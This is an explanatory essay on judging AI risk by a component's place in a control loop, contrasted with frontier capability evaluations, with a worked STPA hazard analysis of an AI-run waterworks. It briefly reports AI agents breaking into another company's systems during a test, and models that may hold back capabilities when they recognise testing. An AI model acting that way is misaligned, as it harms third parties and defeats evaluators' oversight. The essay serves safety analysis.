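# Assessing AI Risk by a Component's Place in a Control Loop Rather Than by Model Capability

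## What it means for an AI component to sit in a control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and acts again. A thermostat and a heated room form one, as do a pilot and an aircraft. AI models now work inside such loops, placing trades, ranking patients for treatment or changing the code of the companies that built them. Frontier AI evaluations, the tests that developers run on their most capable models, mostly measure what a model can do. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power ask what each part of a system senses, what it can change, how fast it acts and who can correct it. The two approaches can lead to quite different assessments of the same model.

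Suppose three towns use the same language model in their water systems. In the first town, staff give the model last month's logs and it drafts a report. In the second, it reads live tank levels and recommends pump settings to an operator, who accepts or rejects them. In the third, it sets the pumps itself. The model's benchmark scores are the same in all three towns, but a serious error produces a misleading paragraph in the first, a bad recommendation that the operator may catch in the second, and an overflowing tank or dry fire hydrants in the third.

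### The parts of the loop

Where the model sets the pumps, it is the controller, meaning whatever issues the actions. The controlled process is the tank, the pipes and the water in them. A sensor reports the water level back to the controller, and this returning information is the feedback. The controller also needs a picture of the process: how full the tank is, how fast the town is drawing it down, what one more pump would do. Engineers call this picture the process model. (It is not the same thing as the AI model, although an AI controller holds its process model somewhere in its weights and its latest inputs.)

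Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) says a controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The report-drafting model has no way to affect the pumps, so it is not a controller. Where the AI model only recommends settings, the operator is the controller, and the AI's output informs the operator's model of the process.

Many accidents start with a wrong process model. Leveson describes operators, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and elsewhere, who commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve.

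Gain is how strongly a controller responds to a given deviation. If a controller adds 20 cubic metres per hour of pumping for every centimetre the tank level is below its target, a shortfall of 5 centimetres adds 100 cubic metres per hour. With twice the gain, the same shortfall would add 200 cubic metres per hour.

Delay is the time between a change in the process and the response to it. It builds up because a pump may not react at once, the water level takes time to move, and sensors report only at intervals. If the tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and takes in 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, the level rises 50 centimetres an hour, and a reading that arrives half an hour late is 25 centimetres too low. If that reading puts the water 20 centimetres below the rim, the tank is already overflowing. Faster feedback is also often less accurate. Leveson notes that waterworks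 staff can check for contamination quickly by measuring leftover chlorine, while laboratory analysis of samples is more accurate but takes longer.

Two components are coupled when one's behaviour changes the other's. Two pumping stations on the same main are coupled through the water pressure, even if no cable connects them. When one pumps harder, the pressure gauge at the other rises, and the controller there reduces pumping.

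A loss is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as a flooded street or an outbreak of illness. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, low pressure in the water mains is harmless on most days, but during a large fire it leaves the crew without water. Engineers work on hazards because they can influence them, whereas a waterworks can do very little about the fire itself.

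Feedback can correct a deviation or enlarge it. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, negative feedback subtracts from a system's input and makes control more predictable, while positive feedback adds to the input and can cause oscillation or instability. The tank normally runs on negative feedback. When the level falls, the pumps speed up and the level recovers. If a water main cracks, however, pressure drops, the controller pumps harder, the extra pressure widens the crack, and pressure drops further. The controller is still following the same rule, but the rule now enlarges deviations because the process has changed. The control textbook hosted by Caltech describes feedback as an interaction between systems that each influence the other. On that view, it makes sense that nobody could identify the danger by examining the controller alone.

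A pump control loop with no AI in it failed at Missouri's Taum Sauk plant in December 2005. The plant stored energy by pumping water up to a mountainside reservoir. According to a filing with the Missouri Public Service Commission (2007), three transmitters measured the water level for everyday control, the pumps stopped on an operator's setting or at a fixed elevation, and a separate protection system could also stop them. Water Power Magazine reported that the commission's staff concluded that the level sensors had broken free of their anchoring and the emergency sensors sat too high to be effective. The pumps therefore kept running after the reservoir was full, and it collapsed. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that the collapse sent more than a billion gallons of water down the mountain, knocked a house off its foundation and injured three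 children.

A more capable controller might have compared the level reading with the volume already pumped and caught the mismatch, so capability matters somewhat even here. But the staff called the breach a management failure, because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable and had not repaired them. The company was itself a controller, acting on the plant through maintenance over a period of weeks, and it did not act on the feedback it had.

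### Position

Six attributes describe a component's position in a control loop: what it senses; what changes it can make without anyone else's approval (its control authority); how fast it acts relative to the process; whether anyone can undo its actions; who checks it; and how many copies act at once. For the three towns, these attributes are roughly as follows.

| Attribute | Drafts the report | Recommends settings | Sets the pumps |
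|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Last month's logs | Live levels, pressure and demand | The same live readings, which now include the effects of its own last command |
| Control authority | None over the pumps | None without the operator's approval | Pump speeds, up to the limits of the plant's interlocks |
| Speed relative to the process | Weeks behind the tank | As fast as the operator reads and acts | Seconds, far faster than the tank fills |
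| Reversibility | Staff can correct the text until someone acts on it | The operator can refuse; after that, the same as setting the pumps | A pump stops quickly, but spilled water stays spilled |
| Who checks it | Colleagues, over days | The operator, before each action | Alarms and interlocks, then the operator afterwards |
| Number of copies | One per report | One per control room | One per station, perhaps in every town the vendor serves |

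Drafting reports is riskier than it looks in the table. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, point out that an AI system's output can act indirectly, by informing people who then make decisions, and that it may be unclear where its effects take place. If the report understates the wear on a pump and the council puts off replacing the pump as a result, the model is part of a control loop that takes years to complete.

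Recommending settings is probably the least stable of the three positions. Only the operator's check separates it from setting the pumps, and Williams and Yampolskiy note that as a system becomes more automated, its operators pay less attention and understand it less well. An operator who has accepted four hundred good recommendations in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. At that point the model is effectively setting the pumps, although the software hasn't changed and no one has had a reason to rerun a benchmark.

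Williams and Yampolskiy turn several of these attributes into a scoring sheet. To judge whether people could intervene before an accident, an assessor records the delay before the AI's output affects its target (seconds, hours, days), how observable the system is on a scale of 0 to 5, how often a human checks it when nothing seems wrong, and how easily an operator could correct a failure, also from 0 to 5. Of these, only observability depends much on the AI model itself. The assessor also estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a malicious person has taken control of the component. This estimate is imprecise; in their example, a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant could cause the loss of a day's production if the backup works, or harm millions of people if the backup and the containment both fail.

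Their sheet has no line for the number of copies of the model, which seems to be a real omission. A human operator who misreads a gauge floods one town, but a model that runs the pumps in forty towns can make the same mistake in all of them on the same afternoon.

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, already assigns each piece of software a control category based on how much autonomy it has over hazardous functions, with category 1 for complete autonomous control. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this classification as unique to that standard. Software with more autonomy requires more work to show that it is reliable, so the same program could face light scrutiny in one system and heavy scrutiny in another.

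### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of loops comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), warned that being able to stop a machine is not enough to make it safe. "Human action is a feedback action", he wrote, and people who lack information about a fast machine will not know when to switch it off. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their bodies' position. He thought this problem arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

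The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, came to the subject through the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, where four failures combined. By his account, the operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. Perrow concluded that accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that have both complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can retract a bad decision the next week, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. He advised abandoning, sharply scaling back or redesigning systems that have both properties and could kill hundreds of people at once.

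Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his pessimism. In their view, Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity and can itself cause accidents. Designers can also remove a hazard outright, fit interlocks or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, so that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. Designers of AI deployments can likewise choose a component's position in the control loop. The third town, for example, could give its model a narrower range of pump speeds without retraining it.

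Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the constraints that keep it out of hazardous states. A broken part is only one way this can happen. In her account, the Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software mistook sensor noise for a touchdown and shut off the descent engines early. Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but Leveson argues that it is meaningless to speak of the "safety of the valve" without knowing the plant around it. A benchmark score looks much more like the valve's reliability than its safety. Using the score to measure risk assumes that the component behaves the same alone as it does in the system, and Leveson argues that this assumption fails when there are feedback loops.

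AI researchers have taken up the argument fairly recently. Williams and Yampolskiy built on Perrow in 2021. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA, the hazard analysis method that grew out of STAMP, to frontier AI to complement the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies. In a blog post, Sean Fillingham described an AI agent managing a workflow in which the model, its tools, its permissions and the human overseers all work as designed, but the outcome is still unsafe. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, then analyzed a coding agent at a generic AI company, using a reconstruction from public documents. They want hazard analysis of the whole system alongside model evaluations. These works make a good case that some hazards lie outside the model, but they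 do not measure how much of the risk comes from those hazards.

The word "control" has a second meaning in this literature. In AI safety, "AI control" refers to safeguards designed to hold even if the model they constrain works against them. Mylius analysed a safety case of that kind, and Carlucci and colleagues drew on AI control research for the protections they assumed, so both meanings appear in the same papers. From here on, "control" has its broader engineering meaning of acting on a process in response to feedback. This includes a float valve in a cistern as well as a monitor that blocks an agent's suspicious commands, which is also control in the AI safety sense.

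The example of the three towns shows the effect of changing the loop because it holds the model fixed. In practice, companies often upgrade a model and widen its permissions in the same month, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that AI systems could do harm only with the power people put directly in their control. A model capable enough to acquire access that nobody gave it would break that rule, because its position would then depend partly on its capability. Trading, grid control, clinical triage, agent pipelines and coding agents inside an AI company all offer evidence on how much the risk changes when only the loop does. A rough test in each case is whether a much simpler program, put in the same place with the same permissions, could have caused the same loss.

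## What frontier capability evaluations measure and what they leave out

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Developers usually run them before release and outside any particular deployment. The largest AI companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and which protections to put around it. They write the rules for these decisions themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks.

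### From a threat model to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit version of the procedure, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. OpenAI starts from a threat model, a causal account of how an AI model could cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In one cybersecurity threat model, a single attacker uses an AI model to break into military or industrial systems they could not otherwise have breached.

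The next step is a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the story became realistic. OpenAI has two levels, High for models that significantly increase an existing risk and Critical for models that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

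Testers then try to elicit the model's best possible performance, a step they call elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would look for the same things. Testers run automated tests first, and for each one they set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. They then check the results with slower studies, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials.

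An internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, based on the scores and everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. If the group decides that it has, the model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and also during development if the threshold is Critical rather than High. The company's leadership decides whether to accept the group's recommendations.

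On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. The testers worried that some of the answers had been in its training data, so they built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. It trained the model to refuse more harmful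 requests, added monitors that can halt a task, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the August announcement.

Anthropic's policy used to work in much the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version set capability levels, required protections for each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, gives a central place to periodic Risk Reports, with rules for external review, and moves the notes on the old safety levels to an appendix. It keeps thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But in a Risk Report Anthropic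 argues for an overall level of risk, so it can count monitoring and restricted access as evidence along with test scores. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, stays closer to the original pattern. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds intended to be triggered before a model reaches them.

### Why test the model at all

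A general-purpose model ends up in thousands of products, and its developer could not map the control loop for each one. A capability test avoids this problem. If a model cannot write a working exploit with the best tools and no refusals, it cannot write one in a bank, a waterworks, or a setting nobody thought to list. This inference is strong, provided that the testers elicited at least as much capability from the model as any later user will.

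The test also works before there is a deployment to analyse. For a model with open weights, it is close to the only option, because the developer cannot recall the model or watch how people use it, and whoever downloads it decides what to connect it to. Fine-tuning can also remove trained refusals, so OpenAI suggests that testers fine-tune a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights. The test suits deliberate misuse for a similar reason. An attacker will put the model in whichever position does the most damage, so an assessor can assume a bad position and ask how much the model adds.

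These are good reasons, and they apply best to the harms the frameworks were written for. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021. This criterion is a sensible way to set priorities, but it excludes almost every hazard that comes from a component's position, because a much simpler program in the same place, such as the pump controls at Taum Sauk, could cause the same loss. A model that overfills a town's water tank causes no net new harm, and the damage is far too small to be severe by OpenAI's definition.

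A low capability score can indicate higher risk. A low score is reassuring when the concern is biological weapons, but when a model controls a town's pumps, a low score may mean that it misreads gauges, and a more capable model would probably be safer in the same position. Elicitation makes the mismatch worse because testers record the best the model can do, whereas the town needs to know how badly it can perform.

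At OpenAI, a significant change in deployment conditions can trigger a new assessment, and restricted permissions count as a safeguard. A model meets one of the company's Critical thresholds in biology if people can connect it to laboratory equipment and it completes the synthesis of a dangerous agent without human intervention. Still, most of the analysis of deployment begins after a model has crossed a threshold. If the automated scores stay below their cutoffs, the advisory group may recommend no further action, in which case nobody is required to consider where the model will be deployed.

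### When safety rests on inability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

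As long as an argument from inability holds, almost nothing else matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is able to cause one, times the chance that it tries if able, times the chance that nobody stops it. An assessor puts the first at 1% and has only loose upper limits for the others, 20% and 50%, so the product is at most 0.1%. If a later model is certainly able, that limit rises a hundredfold to 10%, even though neither its alignment nor the safeguards have got worse. The assessor then needs much tighter limits on the other two factors. These numbers are invented, and the three factors are unlikely to be independent, since a more capable model may also be better at avoiding monitors.

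This has already happened in cybersecurity. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then made it confident they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. Less than seventeen months later Astra was Critical, and the case for releasing it had to rest on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Anthropic's ratings have moved in the same direction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that by that month the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

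The tests that could show when the argument from inability is about to stop holding are becoming less informative. The same blog notes that models now score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so the tests can hardly distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and may recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes. A model that holds back during a test would appear to lack capabilities it has.

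Even with good access, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

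When a model's lack of capability can no longer rule out risk, the assessor has to know what the model can access and who is monitoring it, which depends more on the company than on the model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising, for misalignment, than assessing one model at its public release. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

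### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general argument against model-level assessment in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best-known example is the phishing email. A request for a persuasive message looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the harmful part is the link or attachment that the sender adds afterwards. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. They concluded that defences belong mainly outside the model, such as in email filters, and that adversarial testing is most useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

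Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is sometimes, in a practical sense, a property of the model. Some protective measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level. He thought that choosing between them takes care and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

The first step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is correct. The same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and the model often lacks the information needed to distinguish the two settings. Leveson's point about the valve also applies to text.

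The step from there to "defences belong mainly outside" is weaker, because it assumes that someone outside has the power to intervene. Email providers can intervene against phishing, since they filter messages whether or not an AI wrote them. But when a downloaded model helps design a pathogen, there may be nobody between the user and the harm, in which case the last people able to act were those who trained the model and chose to release it. O'Keefe's claim is modest enough to withstand this objection, but it settles little because it leaves open the hard question of which measures belong where.

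OpenAI used both kinds of measure when it released Astra. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, a large gain from changing the model alone. But an attacker who can try a dozen times will probably get past a defence that fails one time in twelve, unless the unsuccessful tricks all fail for the same reason. So OpenAI also relied on monitoring and restricted access, which work only because it runs the model on its own servers.

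Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This does not really weaken the 2024 argument, because a test environment with a route to the internet is also a deployment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from such an environment. The concession does mean that the analysis of context has to start well before release.

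### The loop inside the score

For AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, capability, like safety, depends on more than the model. It also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's context, tools, memory and checks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that among models of similar strength, the harness often affects an agent's score more than the choice of model does.

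An agent can be described as a control loop. At step $t$ the agent has a state $s_t$, which is everything in its context window plus any stored memory. The harness selects the part of this state to show the model, written $c(s_t)$. The model responds with an action $a_t$, sampled from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as an error message or a test result, and the harness combines $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ into the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Information carries over to the model's next step only if the harness puts it back into the context, and the model can correct a mistake only if the harness shows it the consequences.

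Zhang and colleagues therefore call the harness the controller. It controls the agent's run, which is a smaller loop inside the one where the agent acts on a codebase or a set of pumps. In the outer loop, the model and harness together are the controller.

They call a run stable if, on average, no step takes the agent further from its goal. If $V(s)$ is the distance from state $s$ to the nearest state that satisfies the goal, the condition is

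$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

This condition is stricter than it sounds. A programmer who deletes a bad module before rewriting it would fail the condition on most simple measures of distance, so a lot depends on the definition of $V$, which is left to each task.

Control lag, $\tau = t_c - t_d$, is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly ($t_d$) and a correction reaching the model ($t_c$). If the harness detects a failed tool call at step 12 and the correction reaches the model at step 15, the lag is 3, and the model acts on incorrect information for those three steps. Because the lag is measured from detection, an error that the harness never detects has no lag, although it may do the most damage. The delay in the water tank started when the water itself changed, which seems a better starting point for judging risk.

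To measure how much the harness matters, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on the same 100 software repair tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries or error recovery. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one added self-checks at each step, detected repeated actions, and could roll back to an earlier state. They reported the average percentage of tasks solved.

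| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the average variance due to the model. A different model comes first in each column.

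The ratio of 7.8 depends partly on what was compared. Zhang and colleagues picked models that sat close together on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, which makes the differences between models small relative to those between harnesses. They say that 7.8 is not a universal figure. The changes in ranking are less certain still. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. They also did not measure stability or control lag in the experiment, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from either. The finding that every model gained a lot from the full harness looks solid, and public results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in one coding benchmark with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own.

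Zhang and colleagues' further claim that switching to a better model does not improve an agent's response to anomalies seems too strong. No model can react to an error message it never receives, but a better model will often make better use of one it does receive. In their own data, GLM-5.1 gained 13 points from the full harness and the other two models gained 8.5, so the benefit of a harness depends partly on the model.

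The same model can therefore fall on either side of a release threshold, depending on the harness used to test it. If a developer had set its warning threshold at 60% on these tasks, GLM-5.1 would have stayed below it in the improved harness and exceeded it in the full one. OpenAI anticipates this by testing with the best harness it can find and by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. That is the right way to read the result, but it weakens the best argument for capability testing, which is that one negative result covers every deployment nobody has listed. The result covers only deployments whose harness is no better than the one in the test. OpenAI's framework calls for another look when the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, but OpenAI often won't know when a customer builds a better harness around the same model.

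## How system-theoretic hazard analysis works

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding how a system could become dangerous, preferably before anyone builds it. It is based on STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail, defence and car making. STECA and FRAM also start from the whole system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and trace the loss scenarios that lead to them. The third town's waterworks, where an AI model sets the pumps itself, is small enough to take through all four steps.

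### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analysis starts from what the stakeholders want to avoid. The town might choose two losses:

- L-1: People die or are injured.
- L-2: Water or fire damages property.

Neither loss mentions pumps, sensors or AI, because naming a cause this early would narrow the search. The next step is to list the system states that could lead to these losses:

- H-1: The water in the tank rises above the rim (L-1, L-2).
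- H-2: The pressure in the mains falls below what a fire crew needs (L-1, L-2).

An overflow can injure people by covering the road with ice in a hard frost. "The level sensor fails" is one possible cause of H-1, not a hazard, and an analyst who listed it as the hazard would overlook every overflow that happens with a working sensor. "The tank contains water" is not a hazard either, because the waterworks has to be in that state to do its job. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards.

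Analysts derive the safety constraints by inverting the hazards. The water must stay below the rim (SC-1), and the pressure must stay at or above what a fire crew needs (SC-2). If the tank overflows anyway, someone or something must detect it and stop the inflow (SC-3). A float switch or a night watchman would satisfy SC-3. Analysts leave that choice open at this stage so that they don't rule out a better solution.

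Even these simple constraints leave no safe default. Pumping more endangers the tank, pumping less endangers the fire crew, and switching the AI off would satisfy both constraints only until the town used up its water.

### The control structure

The second step is a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. For the third town it comes to this:

- Management writes the operating procedures and caps the pump speed between 5 and 8 p.m., when electricity is expensive. It receives monthly reports.
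- The operator can suspend the cap. The operator receives an hourly summary, which the AI writes.
- The AI sets the pump speed, up to the cap. It receives the mains pressure continuously and the tank level by radio every 30 minutes.
- An interlock cuts the pumps when the reported level reaches the rim. It uses the same radio readings as the AI.
- The pumps feed the mains, and any water the town does not use flows into the tank.

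An arrow in the diagram means that a controller can give a command, but the command may not arrive, and the recipient may not obey it.

To check the feedback, Leveson and Thomas work backwards from each controller's responsibilities to the information each controller needs, and then to the feedback that must supply it. The operator is responsible for suspending the cap when the town needs more water, so they have to know the current pressure, but they get a summary only once an hour. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw like this.

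### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The analyst goes through all four for every command in the diagram and notes the hazard each could lead to. The table shows this analysis for two commands.

| Type | The AI runs the pumps | The operator suspends the evening cap |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The AI leaves the pumps off while a fire crew is drawing down the pressure (H-2) | The operator leaves the cap in place while the pressure is too low for a fire crew (H-2) |
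| Given when unsafe | The AI runs the pumps at full speed when the tank is almost full (H-1) | The operator suspends the cap when the tank is almost full (H-1) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The AI starts the pumps after the pressure has already fallen too low (H-2) | The operator suspends the cap an hour into a fire (H-2) |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The AI keeps the pumps running after the tank is full (H-1) | The operator leaves the cap suspended after demand has dropped (H-1) |

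Running the pumps is the AI's job, so the context is what makes each entry unsafe. The context has to describe the true state of the tank, and the AI's beliefs about it come later, as a possible cause. Each entry then becomes a constraint on one controller, such as "the AI must stop the pumps before the tank is full".

The interlock does not remove any entries from the table, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work or does not fit the situation. STPA applies the same procedure to people as to machines. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, list an engineer's instruction to a coding agent as unsafe if it comes before the agent has finished processing.

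Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. Even if they are, nothing guarantees that an analyst will consider every context. For example, an analyst who never thinks of a fire between 5 and 8 p.m. will miss that case even after filling in all four rows.

### Two accidents in which nothing breaks

The last step is to explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. A controller may have a poor decision rule, or its process model may be wrong because its feedback is missing, late, false or misread. Both of the following scenarios start from a wrong process model.

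In the first, the AI keeps the pumps running after the tank is full. As in the earlier example, the tank takes in 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, and the level rises 50 centimetres an hour. The AI's instructions are to fill the tank until the reported level is 10 centimetres below the rim. At 2:00 a.m. the radio reports a level 20 centimetres below the rim, so the AI keeps pumping. The water reaches the rim at 2:24. The next reading arrives at 2:30, and the AI and the interlock both stop the pumps, but by then 10 cubic metres have spilled onto a freezing road.

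The sensor was accurate, the radio transmitted on time, the AI followed its instructions, the pumps ran as commanded, and the interlock tripped at its set level. A reading every 30 minutes had been enough for an operator who topped up the tank slowly. At the new filling rate, the water rises through the 10-centimetre margin in 12 minutes, so the analysis adds a requirement that the AI must not fill the tank at that rate on a reading more than 12 minutes old. Alternatively, the town could keep the radio and limit the net inflow to 40 cubic metres an hour, so that the level rises only 10 centimetres between readings.

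In the second scenario, the operator leaves the cap in place during a fire. A warehouse catches fire at 6:40 p.m., and the hydrants pull the mains pressure down from 4 bar to 1.5, below the 2 bar the fire crew needs. The AI is already running the pumps at the capped speed and is not authorized to exceed it. At 7:00 it sends its hourly summary, which gives the average pressure, as its specification requires. Forty minutes at 4 bar and twenty at 1.5 average about 3.2. The operator's procedure is to suspend the cap if the reported pressure is below 2, so the operator does nothing, and the crew has to wait for the next summary.

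The fire crew might phone the waterworks, but in a worst-case analysis the analyst doesn't count on that. One remedy is to report the lowest pressure as well as the average, or to give the operator a live gauge. Another is to let the AI suspend the cap itself. That would widen its control authority and add a column to the table, so the analyst would have to go back to step three.

A basic control program given the same readings and instructions would have caused both accidents. A more capable model might have prevented the first, as it might have at Taum Sauk, but it could have helped with the second only if someone had let it depart from the summary's format.

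### What older methods would find

The older hazard analysis methods focus on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a system, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from an accident and works down through AND and OR branches to the failures that could produce it, often assigning each a probability.

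An FMEA of the waterworks would cover a sensor that reads low, a dead radio and a seized pump. It would probably miss both scenarios, because neither involves a component failure. A radio that reports every 30 minutes is working as intended, and so is a summary that gives the average.

A fault tree would come closer. The tank overflows if the AI overfills it and the interlock doesn't trip. If the engineer puts the chance of each at one in a thousand per fill and treats them as independent, the tank should overflow once in a million fills. But the AI and the interlock share the same reading, so they go wrong together. When the level rises 25 centimetres between readings, the last reading before the AI's stopping point is between 35 and 10 centimetres below the rim. If it is less than 25 centimetres below, the tank overflows before the next reading. If the readings are spread evenly across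 that range, this happens on three fast fills in five. The town would soon notice overflows this frequent, unless the AI filled the tank that fast only on rare nights.

The fault tree for the dry hydrants would probably include a branch labelled "human error" for the operator's failure to respond. The engineer could assign that branch a probability without finding out that the operator was reading an average.

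A careful engineer could add "reading out of date" to either analysis, but nothing in the method would prompt the idea. STPA's standard list of causes includes late feedback. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, points out that models based on chains of failures run in one direction and leave out loops. Some accidents also happen without any failure. In one example from Leveson and Thomas, every device worked, but a car ferry in Washington state arrived full of rental cars that nobody could drive off. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, and the ferry had moved them.

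### Evidence that it helps

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. But they developed and teach the method, and for the comparisons they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on it.

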